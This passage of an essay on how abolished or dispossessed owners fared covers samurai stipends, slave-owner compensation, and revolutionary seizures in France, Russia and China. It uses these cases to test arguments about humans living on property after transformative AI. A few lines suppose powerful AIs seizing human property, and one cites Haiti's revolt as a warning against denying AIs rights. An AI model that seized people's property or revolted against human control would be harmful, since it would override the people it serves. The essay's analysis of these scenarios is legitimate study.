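When the domains were abolished, the national government took over the whole cost of the stipends paid to the lords' retainers, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend(100Yen)*. *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023) puts the cost at a quarter to a third of government spending in the 1870s. Samurai Archives, an online reference site, says payments took as much as half of state revenue. Meanwhile, a conscript army created in 1873 was doing the job for which the samurai had once been paid in rice.

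Later in 1873 the government began to tax stipends. In December it also offered to buy out anyone who received less than 100 koku a year, a koku being about 180 litres of rice. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* reports that a samurai who gave up his stipend received six years' worth of it, half in cash and half in bonds that paid 8%. If his stipend was worth 50 yen a year, he got 150 yen in cash, plus bonds that paid 12 yen a year. The government opened the offer to larger stipends in 1874, and 94,656 samurai took it within three years.

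One of the volunteers, Abei Iwane, petitioned to give up his stipend, but officials in Fukushima kept trying to return the petition. They probably did so out of kindness, because they feared that samurai without stipends would starve. Abei wrote to the governor that he was overjoyed to lose his stipend, and that a man who took unearned income for a day robbed someone else of a day's labour. The decision may have been easier for him because he had little left to lose. His father's hereditary stipend had been 65 koku, and his own was 16.

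In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid entirely in bonds. The terms were harshest for the largest stipends. The table gives a selection from the scale in Basco and Tang, and its last column multiplies the two before it:

| Yearly stipend, in yen | Bonds received, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Yearly interest as a share of the old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 or more | 5 | 5% | 25% |
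| 10,000–20,000 | 6.5 | 5% | 32.5% |
| 1,000–2,000 | 7.5 | 5% | 37.5% |
| 500–600 | 8.75 | 6% | 52.5% |
| 100–150 | 11 | 6% | 66% |
| 50–75 | 12 | 7% | 84% |
| Under 25 | 14 | 7% | 98% |

A former lord on 70,000 yen a year lost three-quarters of his income but still received 17,500 yen. A samurai on 20 yen lost only 2 per cent of his stipend, but that left him just 19.60 yen a year, and he no longer had a rank that brought him work. Stipends had also shrunk before 1876, as Abei's had, so the last column understates what many families lost. Yearly payments to the class fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after the exchange.

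### What happened to the bonds, and to the rebels

Including the earlier voluntary exchanges, the bonds and cash came to about 210 million yen, nearly half of Japan's national income. The government paid off the 7% bonds by 1891, the 6% bonds by 1893 and the 5% bonds by 1906.

Many samurai had parted with their bonds long before. Holders worried that the state would not pay, and Basco and Tang note that some sold at a discount. Others lost their bonds in speculation, since few had ever run a business. The government also let people use the bonds as capital for new national banks, whose number grew from 6 to 153 in three years. By 1879 samurai and nobles had put up 76% of the banks' capital. But only 27% of the bonds by value went into banks, and the richest holders were former lords in Tokyo, so few ordinary samurai became bankers.

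The exchange of 1876, together with a ban on carrying swords, set off a series of revolts. The largest began in Satsuma in 1877, where more than 30,000 men followed Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution of 1868. An army of mostly conscripted commoners defeated them within the year. The government paid for the war partly by printing money, and by 1880 the price of rice had roughly doubled. A samurai whose rice stipend had become a fixed sum in yen could then buy about half as much rice.

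Most samurai never joined a revolt. Yamada argues that the government had kept potential rebel leaders on its side by giving them places in the new order. About 30% of former samurai found work with the state, and at first they held nearly 80% of its posts. Others taught in schools or started businesses with government loans. In one survey of 342 such projects, 46% did well financially, 19% did badly and the rest had mixed results.

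This explanation is persuasive, but it makes the samurai a poor example of people whom nobody needed. They lost their property as a class, and Japan no longer needed hereditary warriors. But many of them could read, keep accounts and run a district, and Japan badly needed people with those skills.

### How well Millidge's analogy holds

Britain broadly fits Millidge's model. Farmland became a tiny part of national wealth, and manufacturers overtook landowners among the very rich. Peers today who match their Victorian ancestors' wealth own a far smaller share of the national total.

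In the twentieth century, peers' wealth fell in absolute terms as well as being diluted, and much of what they lost went in taxes. The state that levied those taxes answered to voters who had gained leverage through the ballot, strikes and military service. Borretti is right that war can turn the state against idle owners, since estate duty rose steeply during and after both world wars. But the British government did not simply confiscate the great estates in either war, whereas his scenario would suggest that it did.

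There is also some evidence for Assadi's argument that people spare idle owners when they expect to join them. Newly rich families wanted the landlords' way of life for themselves, so they did not want to destroy it, and once they had bought estates they had good reason to want the law to protect their property. Members of the Wills family, for example, who made their money in tobacco, bought country houses across Somerset and Gloucestershire.

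Many heirs of noble families are still rich, which is a common objection to Millidge. Surname evidence supports the objection, at least for Britain, but does not refute him, because he never expected old owners to become poor. The objection also relies on Britain's nobility, which was unusually small and rich. England and Scotland had only about 320 peers when they united in 1707. In Spain and Hungary, 5% or more of the population was noble, and most of those nobles were never rich. The samurai were closer to that pattern, and few of their descendants today live on the proceeds of a samurai stipend.

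Losing rank is also different from losing wealth. Japan's lords lost their domains and armies in 1871 and remained among the richest people in the country. British peers lost their veto in 1911, before the heaviest taxes, and in 1999 all but 92 hereditary peers lost their seats in the Lords. War and mass voting probably contributed more to those taxes than the loss of the veto did. The timing in Britain fits the idea that owners who lose political control lose their money a generation later, but the United States never had a House of Lords, and its top rate of estate tax reached 77% in 1941.

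The old families could fall back on paid work. Former samurai became clerks and schoolteachers, and a landlord's grandson could go into a bank. This is the most awkward fact for people who expect to live on shares after transformative AI, because they may not have that option. Neither the probate records nor the surname study separates heirs who lived only on their inheritance from those who also earned good salaries, so they cannot show how well the old fortunes would have lasted if nobody in the family had been able to find work.

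## Who was compensated when slavery and serfdom ended

Japan gave the samurai bonds when it abolished their stipends. Governments that ended slavery and serfdom also had to decide whether to compensate owners for property the law would no longer recognise. Almost none of the enslaved received compensation, though they were the people slavery had wronged. In Haiti, Russia and Britain's colonies, freed people had to help compensate their former owners, in labour or cash.

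| Settlement | What owners received | Who paid | What freed people got or owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British colonies, 1833 | £20 million | British taxpayers | Four to six years of mostly unpaid labour |
| Washington, D.C., 1862 | At most $300 a head on average, for loyal owners | The US Treasury | Nothing, unless they emigrated |
| Rest of the United States, 1865 | Almost nothing | Nobody | No land and no payment |
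| Haiti, 1825 | 150 million francs, later cut to 90 million | Haitian taxpayers | The whole bill |
| Russia, 1861 | State bonds and cash for part of their land | The freed serfs, over 49 years | Land, often above its market price |

### Britain's £20 million

Britain freed about 800,000 enslaved people in its colonies. In the preamble to the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book), Parliament called it "just and expedient" to free them and promised their owners "reasonable Compensation". The Treasury borrowed £20 million to pay the owners. Official valuers priced the enslaved people at about £45 million, so the compensation covered about 44% of that.

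Owners also received labour. Children under six went free at once, but everyone else became an "apprenticed labourer" for four to six years. According to King's Collections, an online archive at King's College London, apprentices had to work unpaid for their former owners for three-quarters of the working week.

Suppose an enslaved man had a market price of £50 and earned his owner £5 a year after the cost of his keep. Compensation at 44% came to £22. If apprenticeship preserved three-quarters of the yearly gain, six years of it would bring the owner another £22.50. The total would be £44.50, or nearly 90% of the man's price, and about half of it would come from his own labour. Protests ended apprenticeship in 1838, after four years, which would reduce the total to £37, or 74%.

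The owners had bargained for these terms. Ministers first proposed to lend the planters £15 million, but after lobbying they changed the loan to a gift of £20 million. Dozens of MPs and peers owned slaves or had lent money against plantations. The government also needed the colonial assemblies, which planters ran, to pass local laws putting abolition into effect, and it withheld each colony's compensation until its assembly had done so.

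### American owners, paid and unpaid

Congress ended slavery in Washington, D.C., in April 1862, a year into the Civil War. The law, reproduced in Teaching American History's *District of Columbia Emancipation Act*, allowed only owners loyal to the Union to claim compensation. Commissioners valued each enslaved person separately, but the total could not exceed an average of $300 per person. They approved 930 petitions covering 2,989 people, according to the National Archives' *The District of Columbia Emancipation Act*. The sculptor Clark Mills asked for $1,500 for Philip Reid, who had helped cast the statue on top of the Capitol. Mills received $350.40, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Freed people got no money for their years in slavery, though the government would spend up to $100 on each one who agreed to leave the country.

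Some slave owners outside Washington also received money. In 1863 the army wanted Black soldiers from Maryland, a slave state that had stayed in the Union, and offered loyal owners up to $300 for each man they freed to enlist. Amanda Kleintop's *Compensated Emancipation in Maryland during the Civil War* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2025) found that the federal government probably paid only 25 of these claims, worth $6,900 in all. It spent nearly $40,000 on salaries and offices for hearing owners' claims. Maryland paid 3,627 owners $100 each. It also paid bounties to more than 3,400 formerly enslaved soldiers, but for enlisting rather than as compensation for slavery.

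Kleintop argues that the offers helped to persuade Maryland's owners to accept abolition in 1864. After the war, the government no longer needed their support or their recruits. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, made any claim for the loss of a slave "illegal and void", even if the owner had stayed loyal. Samuel Harrison, a loyal owner who had filed a claim, later complained that the government had not kept its word to people like him.

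A planter who had bought slaves on credit could lose them to emancipation and still owe the price. The historian Giuliana Perrone finds that most courts enforced such debts, which left the loss with the buyers. The Calhoun family had mortgaged a large share of the people it enslaved, and its South Carolina plantation, Fort Hill, was auctioned in 1872.

### Haiti's bill for its own freedom

France freed the slaves of Saint-Domingue, its richest colony, without paying their owners. Its officials proclaimed emancipation there in 1793 because they needed soldiers against Britain and Spain, and Paris ratified the decision the next year. Napoleon later sent an army to restore slavery, but the former slaves defeated the army and declared Haiti independent in 1804. Assadi cites their revolution as a warning against denying AIs rights.

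In July 1825 a French squadron of 14 warships brought Haiti an ordinance from King Charles X. France would recognise Haiti's independence if it paid 150 million francs to the former colonists in five yearly instalments and halved its customs duties for French ships. The French national library's *Haiti's independence debt* puts the sum at at least ten times Haiti's annual revenue. To pay the first instalment, Haiti borrowed 30 million francs in France at 6%. It received 24 million after the bankers' commission, so it paid 7.5% interest on the money it received and still had to find another 6 million.

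The colonists were to receive a tenth of their property's 1789 value. An earlier Haitian president, Alexandre Pétion, had been willing to discuss paying for land and buildings, but not for people whom France itself had freed. The French commission that handled the claims ignored this distinction, although France had abolished slavery in the colony three decades earlier. Enslaved workers had made up 30–60% of a plantation's value, and an owner without papers for his estate could base a claim on how many people he had held, valued at 2,000 to 4,500 francs each. If he had held a hundred people valued at 3,000 francs each, he could claim a tenth of the total, or 30,000 francs.

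The indemnity resulted from French merchants' interests as well as the planters' own influence. Lewis (2022), in *A Commercial (Neo)Colony?*, argues that the merchants wanted to trade with Haiti, which required France to recognise it, and that the indemnity was meant to placate planters who still hoped to reconquer the island. Some of the most influential royalist families had lost plantations in the colony, according to the French human rights league (LDH, 2025). Haiti's government had already accepted the principle of an indemnity before the warships came, so the navy probably did more to set the amount than to establish the claim.

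Haiti soon defaulted, and in 1838 France cut the total indemnity to 90 million francs, payable over thirty years. Haiti finished paying it in 1878 with money from a new French loan, which it repaid in 1922. Radio Principal FM's *Réparation de la dette de l’indépendance* (2026) reports that the French National Assembly has adopted a bill that provides for assessing the sums involved.

### Russia's redemption payments

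Russia freed about 23 million privately owned serfs in 1861. A serf could not leave his lord's estate and owed him labour or rent. Officially, landlords were paid only for the land they transferred to the villages, not for giving up their power over people.

That price depended on the rent the serfs had paid, not on the land's value. If a peasant had owed 9 roubles a year, officials divided this by 6% to get a price of 150 roubles. The state typically advanced the landlord 80% of the price in bonds, here 120 roubles, and the village owed him the rest. The peasant then repaid the state 6% of its advance, or 7.20 roubles, every year for 49 years, about 353 roubles in total.

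By one widely used estimate, Russia's freed serfs were charged about 870 million roubles for land worth about 650 million. In the north, many serfs had earned their rent in workshops and factories, so basing the price on rent made them pay for their own labour as well as for land. Landlords also kept some of the fields that peasants had farmed. But many landlords received less than these prices suggest, because they had mortgaged their estates to state banks, which deducted the debts from the bonds the landlords were paid in.

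The tsar compensated the nobles because he could not govern without them. They officered the army, ran the countryside and sat on the committees that discussed the reform. But the Crimean War had drained his treasury, so he passed the cost to the peasants. The state cancelled their remaining payments only after the revolution of 1905. Most landlords had been paid long before then, though those who still held estates lost them in 1917.

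### Power, law and price

Owners with equally good title fared differently, so legal principle does not explain who got paid. French colonists got nothing in 1794 from a revolutionary government that needed their slaves as soldiers, but they got an indemnity in 1825 from a king who was friendly to them. Loyal owners in Washington were paid, while most loyal owners in Maryland never received the money the federal government had promised them for slaves who enlisted.

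Americans widely understood the Constitution's guarantee of just compensation to cover emancipation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Public Debt Clause*. Congress took slaveholders' claims for compensation seriously enough to write a ban on them into the Constitution. But a majority that can amend the Constitution can also remove an owner's protection, and this one did so while most of the South's former slaveholding states had no seats in Congress.

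Britain provides the strongest evidence that legal principle led governments to compensate owners, because it paid planters whose power was fading. The Reform Act of 1832 had abolished some of the parliamentary seats they relied on, and a revolt by tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica in 1831–32 had shown how hard slavery would be to maintain. But Parliament was full of landowners, who had their own reasons to avoid a precedent for abolishing property without payment, so it is hard to separate their respect for the principle from their interests.

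Cost also affected whether governments compensated owners. Britain's £20 million was roughly a twentieth of a year's national income, and the government could borrow it easily. Compensation in Washington, D.C., cost less than $1 million. Law & Liberty's *Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment and Compensation for Emancipation of Slaves* reports that Congress estimated the cost of paying every American owner at $1.6–2 billion, or roughly half the value of all property in the South. The Union already had war debts of more than $2 billion. Haiti was far less able to afford its payments than the United States would have been, but it had little choice about paying.

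The power that owners still held explains the pattern of compensation better than legal principle does, if power includes being useful to someone stronger. The owners who received substantial sums could all offer cooperation that others needed when the terms were set. Colonial assemblies could obstruct abolition, Russian nobles ran the countryside, and French merchants wanted the planters to stop opposing trade with Haiti. Maryland's loyal owners could offer useful cooperation in 1863, but not by 1868. They had never been defeated in war, so defeat alone cannot explain why the government stopped paying.

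### How slaveholding families recovered

Enslaved people made up about half of the South's wealth before the Civil War. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of the median white Southern household fell by 38%, and that of a household at the 90th percentile fell by 75%. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) studies how these losses affected slaveholders' descendants.

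To separate the loss of slaves from the other damage of the war, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson compared white families who had been equally rich in 1860 but held their wealth in different forms. One family might have owned mostly slaves, and another mostly land or a shop. The 1860 census asked people about their wealth, and a separate schedule listed slaveholders and the people they held. Many slaveholders were hard to identify because their names were common or the schedule gave only initials, so the researchers used two methods, which their 2019 draft describes in detail.

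The first method used surnames as clues to slaveholding. In some counties, for example, a Barksdale was more likely than a Bentley to own many slaves. The second matched individual owners to the schedule and compared those who held many people with those who held one. The researchers then looked for the household heads in the 1870 census, their sons in 1900 and their grandsons in 1940.

Near the top of the wealth distribution, men with slaveholding surnames were about 15% poorer in 1870 than men with other surnames who had been equally rich. Because having such a surname raised the chance that a man had owned slaves by only about 40 percentage points, owning slaves cost a family about 0.15/0.40, or 38%, of its wealth relative to similar families. In the second comparison, men who had owned 18 or more slaves were about 20% poorer than men who had been equally rich but had owned one.

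By 1900 the sons had almost entirely caught up with sons from families that had been equally rich before the war, and by 1940 the grandsons had caught up completely. By the draft's estimate, a gap of at least 5–8% would have remained among the sons if fathers had passed on advantages only through money.

The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the researchers assigned each son the typical wealth of his occupation in his area. A farmer deep in debt was assigned the same wealth as a prosperous farmer nearby. The recovery was also measured relative to other white Southerners. In 1870 the richest slaveholders had about 73% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, and in 1900 the sons of well-off Southerners were still about 12–26% behind comparable Northerners.

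Ager and colleagues think family connections did most to help the sons recover. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders, often from families that had lost less. In the American Economic Association's *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Boustan suggests that these in-laws could provide capital for a new business when a family could no longer borrow against slaves. Edward Copelan, from a Georgia planter family that had lost much of its wealth, took a job as a clerk and became a successful merchant.

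The evidence fits other explanations less well. Slaveholders' sons also recovered in towns, where the comparison families often ran shops and factories, so being better at business is unlikely to explain their recovery. Skill at controlling plantation labour is also an unlikely cause, because sons recovered in counties that grew little cotton. But the evidence for connections is indirect. The study has no direct data on loans between relatives, and it infers who a man's father-in-law was from his wife's first name, age and birthplace.

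Boustan extended the finding to Silicon Valley, though she called the exercise "heroic". She thinks that if a policy took half of the wealth created there, the families might recover through marriages and ties formed at elite universities. Copelan's career suggests that this would work only if those connections led to a job or a business that still paid.

Former slaveholders also kept most of their land, since plans to divide it among freed people had failed by 1866. White Southerners regained control of their states, partly through terror by groups such as the Ku Klux Klan. They passed laws against vagrancy and against luring away another employer's workers, which held down the cost of Black labour. This political control probably helped rich white families stay at the top of Southern society. It is less likely to explain why those who had lost slaves caught up with other rich white families,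 because both groups could benefit from the same laws.

Freed families lacked connections and held political power only briefly. *Black Americans' Landholdings and Economic Mobility after Emancipation* (2024) compares the sons of Black landowners with the sons of Black labourers in 1900. The landowners' sons were more likely to be able to read and to own a home, but this advantage was small compared with the gap between Black and white Southerners.

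## What seizure cost revolutionary governments in France, Russia and China

Assadi expects even powerful AIs to leave human property alone, because seizing it would wreck an economy they depend on. The revolutionary governments of France, Russia and China seized property on an enormous scale, so their experience is a rough test of his claim. The damage was slight in French farming but included millions of deaths in Russia and China, and it was worst where a government kept taking from people whose work it still needed.

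### France abolishes one kind of property to make another

Before the Revolution, property in France often came with public powers. A lord might own a court, a road toll or the only mill his villagers could legally use. The bishop of Lodève could fine anyone who made a door or window in the old city wall. In 1785 a church chapter in Poitiers hired a researcher to find forgotten dues in the archives, for 2,000 livres a year and half of whatever he recovered. *The Effects of Land Redistribution* (Finley, Franck and Johnson, 2020) takes the Lodève and Poitiers examples from the historian John McManners. The Crown also sold public offices, including posts in the courts and the army. Claassen notes that the buyers could resell them, borrow against them or give them in a dowry.

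Rafe Blaufarb argues that the French revolutionaries wanted to separate public power from private property. Public power would belong to the nation, and private property would carry no duties to a lord. To do this, they had to abolish every right that mixed the two, even if its holder had paid for it. A peasant who had owed dues on his field became its full owner, and the lord lost an income that his own family might have bought.

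France's National Assembly meant to compensate lords for some of their losses. In August 1789 it abolished serfdom outright, but it treated many dues as a kind of rent that peasants would have to buy out. In 1790 it set the price at 20 times the yearly payment for dues in money and 25 times for dues in crops, so a peasant who owed 10 livres a year had to pay 200 to end the obligation. Few peasants bought out their dues, and many stopped paying them. In August 1792 the legislature cancelled most dues unless the lord could produce the original title. In July 1793 its successor ended the rest without compensation and ordered the title documents burned. By then France was at war with most of its neighbours and needed peasants as soldiers, and many lords had fled.

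The Assembly offered better terms to owners of public offices. It agreed to refund them, but paid mostly in a new currency that soon lost its value.

### Church land and worthless money

The new currency began with the Revolution's biggest seizure. In November 1789 the nearly bankrupt Assembly put all Church property at the nation's disposal and promised to pay the clergy salaries instead. Local governments began auctioning the property the next year and eventually sold about 700,000 properties, some 6.5% of French territory. From 1793 they also sold about 400,000 properties that had belonged to émigrés, people who had fled the Revolution. These made up another 3.5% of the territory.

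Because the auctions would take years, the government issued bonds called assignats, which holders could exchange for the land. It then printed far more of them than the land was worth. By early 1796 an assignat was worth less than 1% of its face value.

Because of the inflation, the government in effect gave much of the land away. Rural buyers could put down 12% of the price and pay the rest over twelve years. A farmer who bought a field for 10,000 livres in 1791 might have paid 1,200 at once and the other 8,800 in the summer of 1795, when assignats were worth about 3% of face value. Ignoring interest, that second payment was worth 264 livres in coin. Finley and colleagues find no evidence that the central government recovered much from the sales, or that towns where it sold more Church land were richer a century later.

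The buyers' farms did well, however. Finley and colleagues compared wheat yields in 1841 across the 194 of France's 534 districts for which they had records, allowing for soil, access to markets and region. The Church had owned between 0% and 40% of the land in these districts. Yields were about 9% higher where the share of land confiscated from the Church was 10 percentage points higher. Districts with more confiscated land also had less fallow land and more makers of drainage pipe.

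The sales might be linked to higher yields only because the Church had owned the best land. To check, the researchers used each district's distance from the nearest bishop's seat, because bishops had been good at keeping Church land out of laymen's hands and nearly all the seats dated from before 1200. This method also linked the sales to higher yields, but the estimated effect was about six times as large, so its size is uncertain. Valuations of 812 farms and vineyards from around 1790 showed no sign that Church land near a bishop's seat was worth more per hectare.

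Finley and colleagues think the auctions of Church land helped because they simplified property rights. The Church could not sell land without official permission, which the archbishop of Aix had to seek in 1782. Around Caudebec it owned only about 5% of the land, but had at least one plot in 132 of the 136 parishes. The auctions sold land to the highest bidder, and by 1862 farms were larger in the places where more Church land had been sold. Their advantage faded over the century as other districts simplified their own property rights.

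The study compares districts that all lived through the same revolution, so it would not detect a fall in yields across the whole country if the seizures frightened investors everywhere. The results are good evidence that new owners farmed Church land at least as well as the old ones, but they don't measure any harm seizure did to the country as a whole. The effects may have been different for émigré land. Finley and colleagues cite work by Raphaël Franck and Stelios Michalopoulos, who found that emigration led to more equal landholding and, in the short run, lower farm productivity.

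### The indemnity of 1825

The buyers kept their land under every later government. Napoleon needed their support, and in 1801 he got the Pope to promise that the Church would not contest their ownership. When the monarchy returned in 1814, Louis XVIII guaranteed their purchases in his constitution. He gave back only the émigré property that the state had not yet sold.

Charles X compensated the émigrés in April 1825, the same month he signed the demand for an indemnity from Haiti. The law set aside up to a billion francs, roughly what the French state spent in a year, in bonds paying 3%. The bonds traded well below face value, so the émigrés received less than the nominal sum. Taxpayers bore the cost, while the new owners paid nothing and gained, because former émigré land had sold at a discount when buyers feared that its old owners might return.

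The émigrés received compensation because they were back in power. Charles X had been an émigré himself, and many of the deputies who voted on the compensation law stood to benefit from it. Lords who had lost only their feudal dues got nothing, and neither did the Church, although the state had resumed paying its priests.

### Russia, decree by decree

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917 and issued their decree on land the next day. Peasants had been occupying estates for months, so the decree largely approved what they were already doing. The new government soon seized other kinds of property as well.

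| Date | What the government took or cancelled | What owners received |
|---|---|---|
| November 1917 | Land of landlords, Church and Crown | Nothing |
| December 1917 | Private banks | Nothing; the government soon cancelled their shares too |
| February 1918 | The debts of the tsarist state | Foreigners got nothing; Russians with up to 10,000 roubles of bonds were promised new ones |
| June 1918 | Large-scale industry | Nothing |
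| August 1918 | Private housing in the larger towns | Nothing |
| November 1920 | Firms with more than ten workers, or more than five if they had an engine | Nothing |

In the short run, cancelling the debt saved the Soviet government the interest and lost it little credit, since almost nobody would have lent to it in 1918 anyway. The default became a problem later, when the government wanted foreign credit to rebuild. At a conference in Genoa in 1922, Western governments asked it to recognise the old debts first. In response, it claimed a larger sum for the damage their troops had done in Russia's civil war. It got no big loan, but foreign firms were soon trading with it again.

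Industry was harder to take over, because the government had few people who could run it. The June decree left factories with their former owners until officials were ready to take over, and it ordered staff to stay at their posts or face a revolutionary court. The government had rushed the decree out partly because it feared that German investors were buying up Russian shares and that Germany would force it to pay for them, whereas Russian shareholders had no one who could force it to pay.

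### The collapse under War Communism

From 1918 to 1921 the Bolsheviks ran the policy later called War Communism. They banned most private trade, managed industry by central order and sent armed squads into the villages to take grain. The party's 1919 platform, which Assadi quotes, promised measures "paving the way for the abolition of money". The figures below come from the economic historian Alec Nove.

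| | 1913 | 1921 | 1926 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory output, billion roubles at constant prices | 10.3 | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| Coal, million tons | 29.0 | 8.9 | 27.6 |
| Steel, million tons | 4.2 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Cotton cloth, million metres | 2,582 | 105 | 2,286 |
| Grain, million tons | 80.1 | 37.6 | 76.8 |

Factory output fell by four-fifths and the grain harvest by more than half. Petrograd lost about two-thirds of its people between 1917 and 1920, mostly because they left to look for food. In 1921 drought struck the Volga region, where requisitions had left peasants with no reserves, and the famine that followed killed around five million people.

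Assadi presents this as what happens when a government abolishes property rights, but Russia was also at war. Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison estimate that national income per head fell by about a fifth between 1913 and 1917, before the decrees, and was less than half its 1913 level by 1919. The steepest fall came after the seizures began, but it also coincided with the civil war. Anti-Bolshevik armies held the main coalfield and the Baku oil wells for long periods. They also cut the railway that brought cotton from Central Asia, which mills needed whether or not the state owned them. The Allies blockaded Russia until January 1920.

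The grain squads did damage separate from the war's. Peasants who expected to lose everything beyond their families' needs had no reason to grow more than that, and many sowed less. The main anti-Bolshevik armies had been beaten by November 1920, but the government extended nationalisation to small workshops that month, and the towns continued to starve. No historian has reliably measured how much of the damage came from seizure and how much from the war.

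### The retreat of 1921

In early 1921 peasants were in revolt across Tambov province, workers struck in Petrograd, and sailors mutinied at the Kronstadt naval base. The sailors had once been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters. Lenin crushed the mutiny and replaced requisitioning with a tax in kind. The tax for the first year was set at 240 million poods of grain (a pood is about 16 kilograms), compared with a requisition target of 423 million the year before. Peasants could sell whatever was left. The state also leased out small factories, sometimes to their former owners. By 1923 private owners ran nearly nine in ten industrial enterprises, but the state kept the big ones, which employed 84% of the workers.

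Russian output recovered quickly. By 1926 factories were producing more than in 1913, although no landlord had got his estate back and the state still owned the banks, the railways and all large industry. This counts against the idea that taking land and businesses from their old owners caused the collapse. Much of the peacetime damage seems to have come from taking the peasants' crop every year, and it eased when the government took less.

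The recovery makes the revolution look less damaging than it was, though. If output had grown by 3% a year from 1913, it would have been 47% higher in 1926 than in 1913. Two wars caused some of that lost growth, but driving out investors and engineers probably caused some of it too.

### China takes the land, then the firms

China's Communists, who won their civil war in 1949, moved more carefully against owners in the towns than against rural landlords. By official figures, landlords and their families were under 5% of the rural population and owned 38% of the farmland. The land reform law of 1950 took their land, animals, tools and spare grain, and gave them an ordinary share of land to farm themselves, but it protected any shops and factories they owned. Officials organised village meetings at which tenants denounced their landlords, and many of these meetings ended in killings. Estimates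 of the dead range from several hundred thousand to two million or more.

About 300 million peasants in China received land. The grain harvest rose from 113 million tons in 1949 to 164 million in 1952, though the end of the civil war must explain part of the increase. By the end of 1956 the government had moved nearly all the new owners into collective farms, which took over their land.

Private firms in China lost their independence before their owners lost title to them. In 1952 officials pressed businessmen to confess to bribery and tax evasion and imposed fines that drained many firms of cash. The state also controlled bank credit and raw materials and became the main customer for many factories. When it turned whole industries into joint state–private enterprises in January 1956, owners had little to bargain with, and some paraded through the streets with drums to celebrate.

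The Chinese government partly compensated the owners. It valued their firms and promised interest of 5% a year on the valuation for seven years. About 1.14 million people held claims worth some 2.4 billion yuan, so the average holder received about 105 yuan a year, roughly two months' pay for a worker in a state factory. The government extended the payments for three more years, then stopped them in 1966 as the Cultural Revolution began. By then, the owner of a firm valued at 100,000 yuan had collected about 50,000. Discounted at 5% a year to 1956, the ten payments were worth 39% of the valuation, and many owners had accepted low valuations to show goodwill.

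Production in China did not collapse. Official figures, which overstate growth, show industrial output rising by more than a quarter in 1956. The government had kept many former owners on as salaried managers, so the factories lost few of the people who knew how to run them. The best-known case is the Rong family, which owned one of the country's largest textile businesses. Rong Yiren handed over the mills, became a deputy mayor of Shanghai and, in 1993, vice-president of China.

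China's disaster came from its farms. In 1958 the government merged the collectives into huge communes, some of which took even cooking pots. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the state used those reports to set its grain quotas. It also sent millions of farmers to smelt steel. The harvest fell from about 200 million tons in 1958 to 144 million in 1960, and most estimates of the famine deaths lie between 15 and 45 million. Bad management probably did as much harm as lost incentives. The government then compromised, as Lenin had in 1921, and let peasants farm small private plots.

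### What the former owners still had

Both Communist governments could take factories and fields by decree, but they needed accountants, teachers and doctors to cooperate. Many of these professionals came from the classes the governments had just expropriated. The political scientist Tomila Lankina describes the resulting bargain in the chapter *Theorizing Post-Revolutionary Social Resilience*. Lenin began making concessions to the old professional class in the early 1920s, and Stalin later turned them into formal privileges.

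She writes mainly about the *meshchane*, the legal estate of small traders, craftsmen and clerks that made up about 10% of the tsar's subjects. Stanford CDDRL's *The Surprising Persistence of Pre-Communist Social Structures in Russia* describes three ways educated families adapted. Some of the young joined travelling campaigns to teach peasants and workers. Prominent nobles and merchants found quiet jobs in museums, archives and provincial libraries. Doctors and other professionals often kept their posts while their employer's name changed.

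In *The Two-Pronged Middle Class*, Lankina and Libman (2021) looked for evidence of this by matching the 1897 census to about 2,000 present-day districts, excluding Moscow and St Petersburg. Where the *meshchane* share of the population was 10 percentage points higher in 1897, the share of university graduates is now 1 to 3 points higher, depending on which other factors they controlled for. The average graduate share is 13%. Regions with more *meshchane* also had more of the small private businesses that Mikhail Gorbachev legalised in the late 1980s.

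A district can keep its character even if different families come to live there, so Lankina and Libman also surveyed about 1,600 Russians on their ancestry. Their estimates imply that 11% of those who claimed *meshchane* ancestors had a parent in a Soviet-era profession such as teaching, medicine or engineering, compared with 6% of everyone else. They found no clear link between *meshchane* ancestry and high state office. People may misremember or embellish their family history, and the survey could not reach the descendants of those who emigrated or were killed.

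China's record is starker because the state tried harder to hold dispossessed families down. Guangyu Huang's grandfather was a rich landlord in Guangdong who lost most of his wealth. His father had no formal education and made a living extracting persimmon oil. Huang collected trash as a child, then founded an electronics company and became one of the richest men in China. NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* uses his story to introduce research by Alberto Alesina and four co-authors on whether it was typical.

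China's revolutions largely erased the old elite's economic lead at first, but a modest lead later returned. The elite's grandchildren earn about 16% more than their peers, have had more schooling, and are more likely to think that hard work brings success. Alesina and his co-authors conclude that families handed down skills and values after the state had taken their wealth.

The recovery was far from complete. Landlord families had once owned about eight times as much land per head as the average villager, but their grandchildren earn only about a sixth more than an ordinary income. They gained that advantage in an economy that paid educated workers more. An heir with the same education and upbringing but no job to apply for would have gained little from them.

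### Why the cost did not prevent seizure

Assadi is right that seizure can be ruinous, even if much of the damage is attributed to war. But his argument also depends on the ruin deterring people from seizing property, and in Russia it did not.

Part of the reason is that the Bolsheviks did not foresee the fall in output. Assadi reports Trotsky's recollection that Lenin expected socialism to triumph within six months and make Russia the greatest state in the world. The Bolsheviks were also fighting to survive, so in 1918 they cared little about output in 1925. And they had started with almost nothing. A party in that position is far better off in power than in opposition, even if the economy it rules has shrunk by 60 percent.

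Assadi could fairly answer that this supports his advice. The Bolsheviks had no stake in the system they overturned, and he wants AIs to have one. A group with savings to protect might have behaved differently.

Collectivisation in 1929 is harder for him to explain. By then the Soviet state was by far the largest owner in the country, and its leaders had seen what requisitioning did. Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms anyway. They slaughtered close to half the country's cattle rather than hand them over, and by 1933 another famine had killed several million people. But the state's grain collections rose from about 11 million tons in 1928 to nearly 23 million in 1933, out of a smaller harvest, which left the villages without enough to eat.

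## Seizures by states that kept a working economy

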